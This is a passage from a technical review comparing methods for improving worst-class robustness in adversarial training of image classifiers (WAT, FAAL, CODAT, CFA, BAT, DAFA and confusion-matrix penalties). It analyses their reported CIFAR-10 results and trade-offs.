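The extra player doesn't change the goal, because the average loss can never exceed the largest class loss. It does change training, because an easy class whose own weight has nearly vanished still gets a weight of w_0/K, much as uniform sampling protects easy classes in CFOL.

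Because the rule adds up losses over all past epochs, small differences compound. Suppose one class's loss stays 0.5 above another's for 100 epochs, the length of Li and Liu's training. Its weight ends up 1.6 times as large as the other's at η = 0.01, 12 times at η = 0.05, and almost 150 times at η = 0.1. In practice the extra weight narrows the gap in loss and slows this growth, but the example suggests why η = 0.01 barely helped the worst class in Li and Liu's tests.

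Li and Liu prove a bound on the worst-class validation loss, but the bound uses each class's own best epoch. If the network does best on cats at epoch 60 and on dogs at epoch 90, the bound covers those two results but doesn't guarantee that any single checkpoint achieves both.

### The rising price of each further point

WAT's sweep of η on CIFAR-10, tabulated earlier, shows how the trade-off changes as the weighting becomes stronger. The table below gives the points of average robust accuracy lost at each step for every point the worst class gained. It also includes results for two other attacks that Li and Liu ran on the same models.

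| Step | AutoAttack | PGD-100 | CW attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES to η = 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| η = 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 1.23 |
| η = 0.1 to 0.5 | 2.06 | 1.16 | no gain: both fell |

The average accuracy lost per point gained on the worst class rises at every step, as it does in the threshold example. Under AutoAttack, the first 6.4 points gained on the worst class lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points, while the last point lowered it by 2.1. A developer willing to give up half a point of average accuracy for each point gained on the worst class would stop near η = 0.1.

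The exact ratios of average accuracy lost to worst-class accuracy gained are uncertain. The later steps divide by gains of only one or two points, about the size of the sampling error, and the results for the three attacks aren't independent because they share the same models and test images. The weakest setting also breaks the pattern. At η = 0.01, the worst class gained 0.9 points and the average lost 1.0, a ratio of 1.1, but from there to η = 0.05 the ratio was only 0.11. A gain of 0.9 points is well within the noise, so the larger step in the table gives a better estimate of the initial ratio.

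In Li and Liu's test with a single class, raising the weight of the cat class from 0.05 to 0.15 barely lowered average accuracy. This doesn't necessarily contradict the pattern, because the comparison starts below the equal weight of 0.10 and ends above it. Plain training aims at the best average, so the average should be highest somewhere near equal weights and lower on both sides. Two weights on opposite sides of that peak can give almost the same average, even if accuracy drops a lot between the peak and the higher weight. Part of the gain for cats also only reverses the damage done by the low starting weight. Measuring the trade-off would require starting at 0.10, where the gain for cats would probably be smaller and the loss in average accuracy larger.

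### When extra weight lowers both numbers

At a cat weight of 0.25, which made each cat image count three times as much as any other image, worst-class and average robust accuracy both fell. The most likely explanation is that the network labelled more doubtful images as cats and lost accuracy on similar classes, until one of those became the weakest. The same thing happens in the threshold example beyond −0.5, where the easy class becomes the weaker one.

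A fixed weight can't respond when a different class becomes the weakest. WAT and CFOL can move weight to that class, but they do so slowly because their scores add up all past losses. A class that was hard for the first 50 epochs keeps much of its weight even if another has since become weaker. WAT shows signs of the same failure at η = 0.5. Raising η from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered average accuracy under the CW attack from 47.6% to 45.4% and worst-class accuracy from 33.3% to 32.5%. Clean accuracy also fell, by 1.7 points on average and 2.2 points for the worst class.

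Giving a class more weight also can't add information that the training images lack, and the class that is weakest on training images isn't always the weakest on test images.

### FAAL: a limit on how far the weights can move

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, a different group from the one behind TRADES, keep the worst-class game but restrict the opponent. Their method, FAAL, allows only weights q that stay close to equal weights:

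$$\min_\theta\; \max_{q:\; \mathrm{KL}(U,\,q)\,\le\,\tau}\; \sum_{c=1}^{K} q_c\,L_c(\theta)$$

U is the equal weighting and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At τ = 0 the method is plain adversarial training, and as τ grows it approaches the unrestricted game. It is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst data distribution within a fixed distance of the observed one.

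The limit is loose enough that, with ten classes and τ = 0.5 (the value used for fine-tuning on CIFAR-10), a single class could receive up to about 57% of the total weight if the others shared the rest equally.

FAAL calculates new weights for every batch:

1. Attack the images in the batch with PGD.
2. For each image, subtract the probability of the correct class from that of the most likely wrong class. Average these margins within each class.
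3. Use a convex optimisation solver to find the allowed weights that make the weighted sum of margins as large as possible.
4. Multiply each image's cross-entropy loss by the weight of its class, and update the network.

The margins lie between −1 and 1, while cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes could dominate a class's average cross-entropy. The supplement to *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* compares weights based on each and finds that margins help the worst class more.

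Since FAAL keeps no information from earlier batches, it reacts immediately when the weakest class changes, but it also reacts to noise. A batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images contains about 13 per class, and the solver moves the weights to the limit whenever the class margins differ even slightly. On CIFAR-100, a batch of that size contains no images from about 28 of the 100 classes, and FAAL gives those classes a margin of −1, as if they were perfectly safe.

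FAAL's main attraction is speed. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned already trained WideResNet-34-10 models for only two epochs. They also combined FAAL with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's parameters as well as the images during training. Each cell below gives average and worst-class robust accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Starting model | Before | After FAAL | After FAAL with AWP |
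|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.5 / 24.4 | 50.8 / 35.7 | 52.5 / 36.9 |
| TRADES | 52.5 / 23.2 | 50.9 / 35.3 | 52.5 / 35.4 |
| TRADES with AWP | 56.2 / 25.8 | 49.9 / 30.6 | 53.9 / 37.0 |

In the first two rows, FAAL with AWP raises the worst class by about 12 points and leaves the average unchanged. But AWP improves average robustness by itself. The last row is a fairer test because the starting model already had AWP. There, the same treatment raised the worst class by 11.2 points and lowered average accuracy by 2.3. That is a loss of 0.2 points per point gained, no more than in the first step of WAT. Fine-tuning the same model without AWP raised the worst class by only 4.8 points and lowered average accuracy by 6.3, so developers should keep whatever technique made the original model robust.

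With an 18-layer network, the result depended on the starting model. After plain adversarial training, FAAL without AWP raised the worst class from 12.9% to 31.1% and lowered the average by 1.9 points. After TRADES, it raised the worst class by only 8.1 points and lowered the average by 4.0. In the supplement, two epochs of fine-tuning with WAT raised the worst class by less than a point. This is expected, because WAT's weights build up over many epochs. At η = 0.1, a class whose loss is 0.5 higher than another's would gain only about 5% in relative weight after the first epoch.

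When Zhang and colleagues trained the 18-layer network from scratch, FAAL with the TRADES loss reached 48.5% average and 33.6% worst-class accuracy, compared with 49.1% and 20.7% for TRADES. That is 12.9 points better on the worst class and 0.6 worse on average, but they applied weight averaging to FAAL and reported no TRADES baseline with it. In the two earlier CIFAR-10 comparisons, weight averaging raised TRADES's average accuracy by 1.4 to 1.7 points and its worst-class accuracy by 1.8 to 2.5. If it improved this baseline similarly, FAAL would be 10 or 11 points better on the worst class and about 2 worse on average, close to the average drop in the fairer fine-tuning test. The paper also reports the best results under AutoAttack, and FAAL uses no validation set, so the choice of checkpoint may have inflated some of the figures.

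### CODAT: weights from a formula

*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* replaces the solver with a formula. Its method, class optimal distribution adversarial training (CODAT), measures the distance from equal weights by the χ² divergence, which for equal starting weights is

$$\chi^2 = K\sum_{c=1}^{K}\left(w_c - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2 \le \kappa$$

where κ is the limit (the paper's η). If L̄ is the average of the class losses in a batch and s their standard deviation, the worst allowed weights are

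$$w_c = \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \sqrt{\kappa}\,\frac{L_c - \bar{L}}{s}\right)$$

Substituting them into the weighted loss leaves a simple training objective:

$$\min_\theta\; \bar{L} + \sqrt{\kappa}\,s$$

CODAT therefore trains on the average class loss plus a penalty for differences between the class losses, and doesn't need to update the weights separately. At κ = 0.3, the value chosen for a ResNet-18, a CIFAR-10 class has a weight of 15.5% if its loss is one standard deviation above average and 21% if its loss is two standard deviations above.

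Under AutoAttack, CODAT reached 46.6% average and 32.3% worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.5% and 24.5% for TRADES. The price was 0.38 points of average accuracy per point gained. WAT, trained in the same setting, reached 46.8% and 30.9%, so CODAT's lead on the worst class is about the size of one standard error. It was larger with a WideResNet-34-10, where both methods averaged about 50% and CODAT had 33.4% on the worst class against 30.3%. (The paper also ranks the methods by a new score, but it equals e^ρ and so has the same weaknesses as ρ.)

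Nothing in the formula keeps the weights above zero, and this flaw becomes serious as κ grows. A class whose loss is more than 1/√κ standard deviations below average gets a negative weight. Training then raises the loss on that class, because the penalty for unequal losses outweighs the benefit of a lower average. At κ = 0.3, the loss must be 1.8 standard deviations below average, which is uncommon among ten classes. The threshold falls to 1.1 standard deviations at κ = 0.8, the value chosen for the WideResNet, and to 0.7 at κ = 2.

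A sweep of κ from 0.1 to 2.0 on a ResNet-18 fits this account. Average robust accuracy fell throughout, while worst-class accuracy rose and then fell. The paper attributes the fall in worst-class accuracy to too wide a choice of weights, which makes the model too conservative. Negative weights could also contribute, and a developer could check by setting them to zero, rescaling the rest and repeating the sweep.

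## Class-specific radii and shifts of effort between similar classes

Besides weighting each class in the loss, a developer can change the strength of the training attack for each class, but researchers disagree about whether weak classes should get a stronger or weaker attack. FRL trains weak classes at a larger radius. Wei and colleagues train them at a smaller one, and Sun and colleagues weaken the attack on images that are easy to fool. *DAFA* also uses larger radii for hard classes. All of these papers report gains for the weakest class. Much of the disagreement depends on the training loss and on whether the radii of similar classes change at the same time.

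### Why a weaker attack might help

Wei and colleagues found that training radii above 8/255 hurt the hard classes at the best epochs in their eight CIFAR-10 models. They concluded that hard classes need a smaller radius than easy ones, and that FRL's larger radii mainly reduce overfitting late in training.

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, by four of *DAFA*'s six authors, suggests a mechanism at the level of single images. Suppose a simple classifier gives the correct class a probability of 73% on a hard image and 98% on an easy one. An attack that lowers the raw scores of both images by the same amount might reduce these probabilities to 50% and 95%. The shortfall from 100% then rises from 27 to 50 points for the hard image, but only from 2 to 5 for the easy one. Training responds roughly in proportion to this shortfall, so a stronger attack makes hard images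 dominate training even more.

The paper then compares the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 training images at radii from 0 to 8/255. As the radius increased, the network's error grew a lot on the hard images but hardly changed on the easy ones. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, the network began to fit the hard images under attack, and its robust accuracy on test images started to fall. Both changes were sharper at larger radii. The paper concludes that the network was memorising the labels of the hard images instead of learning anything that carries over to new ones.

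However, a hard image does not always belong to a hard class. An oddly shaped car is a hard image in an easy class, and many images in the hard cat class are easy. The experiment therefore supports using weaker attacks on particular images more directly than using a smaller radius for all cats.

### CFA: a radius and a β for each class

Wei and colleagues' method, CFA, adjusts both the radius and the TRADES weight β. After each epoch, it takes t_k, the share of attacked training images of class k that the network classified correctly, and sets

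$$\varepsilon_k \leftarrow (\lambda_1 + t_k)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \beta_k \leftarrow (\lambda_2 + t_k)\,\beta$$

where ε = 8/255 and β = 6 are the usual values. (The printed algorithm multiplies by ε in the second rule too, which is a misprint.) Wei and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 for plain adversarial training and 0.3 for TRADES, where robust accuracy on the training images is higher. They set λ₂ to 0.5.

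With λ₁ = 0.5, a class with t_k = 30% gets a radius of 6.4/255 in the next epoch, and a class with t_k = 70% gets 9.6/255. The rule partly corrects itself, because a smaller radius makes the training images easier and so raises t_k. Suppose a class has t_k = 40% when the radius is 8/255, and t_k rises 4 points for every 1/255 cut from the radius. The first update lowers the radius to 7.2/255, and over the following epochs it settles at about 7.4/255. In the CIFAR-10 run that Wei and colleagues plotted, bird, cat, deer and dog had radii below 8/255, and the easy classes had radii above it.

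The class-specific β enters a rescaled version of the TRADES loss:

$$\frac{L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta_y \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\left(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')\right)}{1+\beta_y}$$

The denominator makes the two weights in each class's loss sum to one. A class with t_k = 0.4 gets β = 5.4 and a clean-loss weight of 0.156, while a class with t_k = 0.8 gets β = 7.8 and a weight of 0.114. The harder class's clean loss therefore has almost 1.4 times the weight of the easier class's, but its penalty for unstable predictions has only about 5% less weight. In effect, this half of CFA is a class weight on the clean loss.

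Wei and colleagues tested the parts separately with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, without weight averaging. The figures are robust accuracies in percent.

| Training | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 46.7 | 20.1 |
| Plain, with class radii | 47.6 | 22.8 |
| FAT | 45.7 | 17.2 |
| FAT, with class radii | 46.8 | 18.9 |
| TRADES | 48.3 | 21.7 |
| TRADES, with class radii | 48.4 | 22.5 |
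| TRADES, with class β | 48.9 | 23.5 |
| TRADES, with both | 49.2 | 23.8 |

Average and worst-class robustness both rise in every comparison. Class-specific radii add 2.7 points to the worst class under plain adversarial training but only 0.8 under TRADES, where changing β helped more. The TRADES baseline had a standard deviation of 0.5 points over five runs, so the 0.8-point gain is weak evidence that smaller radii on hard classes help there.

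*DAFA* includes a new run of the combined settings, again without weight averaging. Average robust accuracy rose by 0.9 points and the worst class's by 2.2, almost exactly as Wei and colleagues reported. Average clean accuracy fell from 84.1% to 81.7%. A likely reason is that CFA's rules don't keep the average radius or the average β fixed. If the network classifies more than half of its attacked training images correctly, the average β rises above 6. A higher β lowers clean accuracy, but it probably doesn't explain the gain in robustness, since raising β from 6 to 9 for every class improved neither average nor worst-class robust accuracy in the earlier sweep.

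### BAT: stopping the attack at the boundary

Sun and colleagues looked at two ways that attacks affect classes unevenly. First, using up to 1,000 very small PGD steps, they found that classes with low robust accuracy take fewer steps to attack successfully. Second, successful attacks make the model predict some classes much more often than others, and the classes with low robust accuracy are among those predicted often. For example, the model misclassifies many attacked cat images and also labels many attacked images of other classes as cats.

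Their method, balance adversarial training (BAT), deals with the first imbalance by stopping each attack early:

1. Start PGD on a training image, with at most ten steps and the usual radius as a cap.
2. After each step, check the network's prediction.
3. Stop as soon as the prediction is wrong. Keep the last image that the network classified correctly, x⁻, and the first one it got wrong, x⁺.
4. Train on these two images in place of the full-strength adversarial example.

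The loss has two parts:

$$L_{\text{source}} = L(f_\theta(x^-), y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x^+)\right)$$

$$L_{\text{target}} = \mathrm{KL}\left(U, f_\theta(x^-)\right) + \mathrm{KL}\left(U, f_\theta(x^+)\right)$$

U gives every class the same probability. BAT minimises the first part plus α times the second part, so a larger α pulls the network's predictions more strongly towards equal probabilities. This is meant to correct the second imbalance by reducing the network's bias towards any particular wrong class.

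BAT sets the attack strength image by image, although Sun and colleagues describe its goal in terms of classes. Hard classes get weaker attacks on average because more of their images are misclassified early in the attack. If the network misclassifies an image before the first step, x⁻ and x⁺ are both the original image, so the KL term in the first loss is zero and the image receives no training for stability under attack. Such images are most common in the hard classes.

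In an ablation that shows the effect of each part, Sun and colleagues tested the models below on CIFAR-10 with PGD-20. They reported error rates, which are converted here to accuracies in percent.

| Model | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.2 | 63.7 | 52.6 | 26.2 |
| First part of BAT only | 85.0 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 26.1 |
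| Full BAT | 87.1 | 74.1 | 55.5 | 29.7 |
| Full BAT, but with full-strength attacks in the first part | 83.4 | 59.2 | 51.2 | 22.3 |

Stopping the attack early left robust accuracy about the same as with TRADES and raised clean accuracy on the weakest class by 7.5 points. Robustness improved only with the added pull towards equal probabilities. That gain is doubtful, because BAT averaged only 45.9% under A³ in *DAFA*'s tests, nearly 10 points less than under PGD-20 here. The corresponding difference for TRADES is under 3 points. The models come from separate training runs, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. BAT is therefore good evidence that weaker attacks protect the clean accuracy of hard classes, but not that they raise robust accuracy.

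On the second imbalance, *FAIR-TAT* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2024) took nearly the opposite approach. Its training attack pushes each image towards a wrong class, and targets a class more often if the network often predicts that class by mistake. In their comparison, this protected overall accuracy and helped the worst class more than choosing the wrong classes with equal probability.

### Why a larger radius might help

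*DAFA*'s argument for larger radii is about where the boundary between two classes ends up. Take two classes with equal spread and means at η and −η, and train them at radii ε₊ and ε₋. The training attack moves the first mean to η − ε₊ and the second to −η + ε₋. The best threshold lies halfway between them:

$$b = \frac{\varepsilon_- - \varepsilon_+}{2}$$

If the first class has the larger radius, b is negative, so the threshold moves into the other class's territory. At test time the attacker uses the same radius on both classes, and the first class keeps the extra room. (*DAFA* states the theorem in words the wrong way round, but its formula and proof agree with this account.)

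A small experiment on real images gave the same result. Three TRADES models learned to separate CIFAR-10's birds from its cats, each with a different pair of training radii, and were all tested at a radius of 6/255. With equal training radii, the two classes did about equally well. With unequal radii, the class with the larger radius had higher accuracy, both on clean images and under attack.

This doesn't contradict Wei and colleagues' experiment, because they raised the radius for every class at once. The earlier threshold example shows the difference. The class means were at ±2 before the attack, and the standard deviation was 2 for the hard class and 1 for the easy class. In the table below, the training radii vary, the test radius is always 0.5, and the accuracies are in percent.

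| Training radius, hard class | Training radius, easy class | Hard class | Easy class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 78.5 | 92.2 | 85.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 76.3 | 94.2 | 85.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 82.0 | 87.9 | 84.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 74.7 | 95.2 | 85.0 |

Wei and colleagues found that a larger radius for both a hard class and its neighbour hurts the hard class. Increasing the hard class's radius while reducing its neighbour's helps the hard class. The eight models are therefore evidence against a large radius for every class, but they provide little evidence about giving neighbouring classes different radii.

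CFA's own gains are harder to reconcile with the example, because CFA corresponds to the last row, where the hard class does worst. The gains must come from something a single threshold leaves out, such as a network's difficulty in fitting hard classes under a full-strength attack, or its memorisation of examples when trained to fit them.

### How DAFA moves effort between classes

*DAFA*'s second idea is to raise a hard class's accuracy mainly by lowering that of similar classes, because this reduces overall accuracy less, as in the earlier example with three classes in a row. Lowering accuracy on trucks would do little to raise it on cats.

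An experiment that Sun and colleagues ran for a different purpose supports this. They removed automobile, frog, ship and truck from CIFAR-10 and repeated plain adversarial training on the other six classes. The weakest class had a robust accuracy of 19.5%, compared with 18.8% when training used all ten classes. Deleting four easy classes barely helped the weakest one, so giving them less weight is unlikely to help it much.

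The method, distance-aware fair adversarial training, works as follows:

1. Train with ordinary TRADES for a warm-up period, 70 of the 110 epochs in the main experiments.
2. For each class i, average the probabilities that the network gives to its attacked training images. Call the average probability of class j p_i(j). The value p_i(i) measures how easy class i is, and p_i(j) how similar it looks to class j.
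3. Start every class with a weight of 1.
4. For each pair of classes, find the harder one, which has the lower p_i(i). Move weight to it from the easier class j:

$$W_i \leftarrow W_i + \lambda\,p_i(j)\,p_j(j), \qquad W_j \leftarrow W_j - \lambda\,p_i(j)\,p_j(j)$$

5. Keep these weights fixed and train for the remaining epochs with the loss

$$W_y\,L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le W_y\,\varepsilon} D\left(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')\right)$$

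The factor p_i(j) makes the transfer larger between similar classes, and p_j(j) increases the amount taken from a neighbour that is doing well. The parameter λ sets the overall strength and is 1 for CIFAR-10. The weight W_y multiplies the clean loss and the radius but not β, because Wei and colleagues found that a high β on hard classes lowers clean accuracy and adds little robustness. *DAFA*'s own tests confirmed this.

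Suppose there are only three classes, and the network's average predictions after the warm-up are these:

| True class | Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Predicted truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Truck | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Cat is the hardest class and truck the easiest. Each class starts with a weight of 1. With λ = 1, a weight of 0.42 × 0.62 = 0.26 moves from dog to cat, and 0.08 × 0.90 = 0.07 moves from truck to each of the other two classes. The final weights are 1.33 for cat, 0.81 for dog and 0.86 for truck. Multiplying them by the base radius of 8/255 gives training radii of 10.7/255, 6.5/255 and 6.8/255.

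The method shrinks the radius for dog the most, even though dog is the second-hardest class. A rule based only on accuracy would have shrunk the radius for truck the most. The weights add up to three, so the method, unlike CFA, leaves the average radius unchanged.

The extra computation is negligible, because training already produces the predictions and the weights are calculated only once. The length of the warm-up has little effect. *DAFA* reports worst-class robust accuracies between 29.3% and 30.6% for warm-ups of 10 to 90 epochs, with averages of about 49% throughout. In principle a weight could become negative, as in CODAT. This would happen to a very easy class if the network predicted it for almost every image of the other classes, so the method sets a minimum weight above zero.

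Measuring similarity in other ways also made little difference. One variant used the cosine similarity between the classes' average internal features, and reached 48.9% on average and 29.6% on the worst class, compared with 49.1% and 30.5% for the standard version. These similarities varied little from pair to pair, so each transfer must have been about the same size, and a class's weight must have depended mostly on its rank in difficulty. Much of the method's gain may therefore come from ranking the classes, and less from taking weight specifically from similar ones. A run with evenly spaced weights based on difficulty alone would test this.

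### What the weights and the radii each contribute

*DAFA* tests the loss weights and the radii separately. Each cell below gives average and worst-class robust accuracy in percent under A³ on CIFAR-10.

| Class-specific settings | TRADES, ResNet-18 | TRADES, WideResNet-28 | Plain adversarial training, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 / 21.3 | 54.0 / 26.2 | 48.7 / 18.3 |
| Loss weights only | 49.4 / 28.1 | 53.3 / 30.3 | 48.5 / 25.5 |
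| Radii only | 49.5 / 23.6 | 53.5 / 28.8 | 48.9 / 15.2 |
| Both | 49.1 / 30.5 | 53.0 / 34.2 | 48.0 / 21.8 |

With TRADES on the small network, the full method raises worst-class robustness by 9.2 points and lowers average robustness by 0.75. If cat is the weakest class before and after, the other nine classes lose 16.7 points in total, an average of just under two each. The loss weights alone account for about three quarters of the gain. The radii add 2.3 points by themselves and 2.4 on top of the weights. On the larger network, they add 3.9 points on top of the weights. The effect of the radii is modest but probably real, since standard deviations for the worst class are around one point and a third, closely related network showed a gain of 2.2 points.

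Weight averaging removes the remaining loss in average robust accuracy. In *DAFA*'s runs with CFA's training schedule, TRADES with ordinary weight averaging reached 50.62% robust accuracy on average and 22.2% on the worst class. Adding DAFA gave 50.63% and 30.0%, and the other nine classes lost less than one point each. Clean accuracy fell by 0.8 points on average and rose by 3.5 on the worst class. Adding both techniques to TRADES without averaging raises both average and worst-class robust accuracy.

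### Plain adversarial training reverses the effect of the radii

The last column of the table counts against the boundary argument. Under plain adversarial training, DAFA's radii lowered worst-class robust accuracy from 18.3% to 15.2%. They also undid about half of the gain from the loss weights. Clean accuracy on the worst class fell from 64.6% to 54.9%.

*DAFA* attributes this to the lack of clean images in plain adversarial training, which uses only attacked ones. TRADES also trains on the original images, so the network still classifies the area around typical cats correctly. Without the originals, a larger radius moves the training images further from them, and the network can assign the space in between to another class. This problem should not arise with two classes, because each has only one competitor. The bird and cat experiment fits this explanation, since larger radii also helped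 under plain adversarial training when only those two classes were present.

A further test used Adversarial Vertex Mixup, a method that trains on random points on the line between the original image and the attacked one. With this method, DAFA's radii raised worst-class robust accuracy by 2 points, to 16.4%. The explanation predicts this change of sign, but this is only one comparison, and the gain is not much larger than its standard deviation of 1.2 points. Sampling between the two images also weakens the attack, so the test changed more than the presence of nearly clean images. Average robust accuracy was only about 42%, 7 points below plain adversarial training.

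Another explanation is possible, because DAFA gives some similar classes a smaller radius than the test attack uses, and the table shows only the accuracy of the weakest class. If that class became dog, for example, the damage would come from a radius too small for dogs rather than one too large for cats. Per-class accuracies would distinguish the two explanations.

### How far this settles the dispute

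The two sets of experiments are consistent for plain adversarial training. The worst class gained 2.7 points when Wei and colleagues gave hard classes smaller radii, and lost 3.0 when *DAFA* gave them larger ones. A developer who uses this loss should leave out DAFA's larger radii, since its loss weights alone raised the worst class by 7.2 points and lowered the average by only 0.1.

For TRADES, the evidence leans towards larger radii on hard classes, which gained 2.2 to 2.6 points on three networks, compared with 0.8 for smaller radii in Wei and colleagues' tests. FRL also supports larger radii, because its loss resembles TRADES, although in Li and Liu's tests they added only 0.7 points to the gain from its loss weights. But CFA and DAFA differ in more than which classes get larger radii. CFA can change the average radius and updates each radius every epoch, while DAFA keeps the average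 fixed and calculates its radii once. They also used different training schedules and chose their checkpoints differently. A fair test would reverse only DAFA's radii, changing each class's radius from W_y ε to (2 − W_y) ε.

*Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the newest argument for larger radii. It proposes larger training radii for rare classes and smaller ones for common classes, and reports better robustness and balance on several datasets in which some classes are rare. In the simplest case, the reason is the same shift of the boundary. Suppose two classes have equal spreads of 1 and, after the attack, their means lie a distance m either side of the midpoint. If one class has K times as many images as the other, training moves the threshold towards the rare class by ln K / (2m). A difference of ln K / m between the two radii moves it back. For K = 2 and m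 = 1.5, this difference is about 0.46.

This supports the claim that a larger radius gives a class more room. It doesn't show that cats in CIFAR-10 need a larger radius, because the dataset has as many cats as it has examples of any other class, and a network may fail on cats for reasons that moving the boundary can't fix.

### How much effort to move

DAFA's λ controls how far the weights and radii spread. The robust accuracies for TRADES on CIFAR-10 earlier illustrated a worsening trade-off, and the clean accuracies in *DAFA* help in deciding how far to raise λ. All figures are in percent.

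| λ | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain TRADES) | 82.0 | 65.7 | 49.8 | 21.3 |
| 0.5 | 82.1 | 69.1 | 49.5 | 26.1 |
| 1.0 | 81.6 | 67.9 | 49.1 | 30.5 |
| 1.5 | 80.9 | 64.5 | 48.4 | 32.0 |
| 2.0 | 79.8 | 62.2 | 47.4 | 29.3 |

All four numbers fall when λ rises from 1.5 to 2.0, so 2.0 is a worse choice than 1.5. The choice between 1.0 and 1.5 depends on how much clean accuracy matters. Moving from 1.0 to 1.5 raises the worst class's robust accuracy by another 1.5 points but lowers its clean accuracy by 3.4 points, to below that of plain TRADES. The largest λ in the table that improves the worst class on both measures is 1.0.

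The three-class example suggests what goes wrong when λ is 2.0. Doubling λ in that example raises the weight of cat to 1.66 and lowers that of dog to 0.62. Each cat image then counts 2.7 times as much as a dog image in the clean loss, and dog images are trained against attacks of only 5/255, although the test uses 8/255. At some point the class whose weight was lowered becomes the weakest, and DAFA can't correct this because its weights are fixed.

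The gain also depends on β. DAFA with λ = 1 raised worst-class robust accuracy by 4.6 points at β = 1, by 6.3 points at β = 3, and by about 9 points at both β = 6 and β = 9. Average robust accuracy fell by between 0.6 and 1.0 points. With DAFA, β = 3 gives 84.6% clean accuracy, 47.7% average robust accuracy and 27.4% worst-class robust accuracy. Raising β to 6 adds 3.1 points to worst-class robust accuracy and 1.4 to the average, but lowers clean accuracy by 3.0 points. Without DAFA, the same change added only 0.2 points to worst-class robust accuracy, so β = 6 is easier to justify with DAFA.

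## Penalising confusions and softening labels

Most of the methods in the last two sections measure how well the model does on each class, then change that class's weight or radius. FAAL, CFA and DAFA measure this on training images. Jin and colleagues argue that this can help the wrong class, because the weakest class on the training images may not be the weakest on the test images.

To measure this mismatch, Jin and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the training and test images with a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10. They compared the two sets of class accuracies using covariance and Kendall's rank correlation, which checks, for each of the 45 pairs of classes, whether the same class has the higher accuracy in both sets. FRL and FAAL both reduced the agreement, and Jin and colleagues' own method kept it higher than either of them.

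Some of this drop is harmless. If a method halves the differences between classes on both sets of images, the covariance falls to a quarter. Once the training accuracies are nearly equal, noise largely decides their order, so the rank correlation falls too. The mismatch is also less of a problem for FRL, which sets its weights from held-out images, than for methods that rely on training images, because a network can memorise attacked training images of cats without getting any better at new ones.

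### Penalising the confusion matrix

Jin and colleagues' alternative is to penalise confusions between pairs of classes. They start from the robust confusion matrix C, in which each entry C_ij is the share of attacked images of class j that the network predicts as class i. They set the diagonal to zero, so each column adds up to the robust error of one class. Here is a small invented example, in percent:

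| Predicted class | Cat images | Dog images | Truck images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | – | 30 | 5 |
| Dog | 40 | – | 5 |
| Truck | 10 | 10 | – |
| Robust error | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The worst-class robust error is the largest column sum, here 50%. Jin and colleagues penalise a related quantity, the spectral norm ‖C‖₂, which is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector of length 1. In this example it is 0.417. If the boundary between cats and dogs moves so that 35% of the images in each class are misclassified as the other, the worst-class error falls to 45% and the spectral norm to 0.383, while the average error stays at 33.3%.

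With equally large classes, the spectral norm can never be lower than the average error. It also limits the worst-class error:

$$E_{\text{avg}} \le \|C\|_2, \qquad E_{\text{worst}} \le \nu\,\|C\|_2, \qquad \nu \le \sqrt{K}$$

The penalty therefore affects both measures. A network can't reduce the norm much without also lowering its average error, which may help explain why average robustness holds up well in the results below.

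Training can't follow the norm directly, because the matrix counts errors and a count has no useful gradient. Jin and colleagues use a differentiable stand-in:

1. Once per epoch, attack the training images, build the confusion matrix and calculate how much each entry affects the norm. This gives a weight for every kind of confusion.
2. In each batch, group the misclassified attacked images by their correct class and the class the network predicts.
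3. For each group, measure how far the predictions are from the correct labels, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
4. Multiply these values by the weights from step 1, and add the total to the ordinary loss with a factor α = 0.3.

In the example, the weight is 0.93 for cats predicted as dogs and only 0.02 for dogs predicted as cats. So the method still uses weights, but it attaches them to particular mistakes. A cat that the network already classifies correctly gets no extra weight. (A variant with a margin γ = 0.1 also includes images that the network gets right only narrowly.)

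The weights still come from training images, so the mismatch can affect them too. Jin and colleagues say that they designed the method to avoid worsening the mismatch, and that the mismatch may be inherent to the dataset.

### What the bound does and does not guarantee

The case for the spectral norm rests on a PAC-Bayesian bound. Bounds of this type limit the gap between training and test error by asking how much random change a network's parameters can tolerate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the worst-class robust error on new images satisfies

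$$E_{\text{worst}} \le \nu\,\|C_{\text{train}}\|_2 + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\nu^2 K}{(m-8K)\,\gamma^2}\left[\Phi + \ln\frac{nm}{\delta}\right]}\right)$$

Here m is the number of training images in the smallest class, n is the number of layers, and Φ grows with the attack radius and the network's depth, width and parameters. If the second term is small, a network with few concentrated confusions on its training images should also do reasonably well on its weakest class at test time.

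The second term of the bound is very large for real networks. A small network might have ten layers of 100 units, weight matrices of norm 1 and inputs of length at most 1. With CIFAR-10's 5,000 training images per class and γ = 1, the term would be about 37, before including the constant hidden by the O notation. An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound this large gives no information about it.

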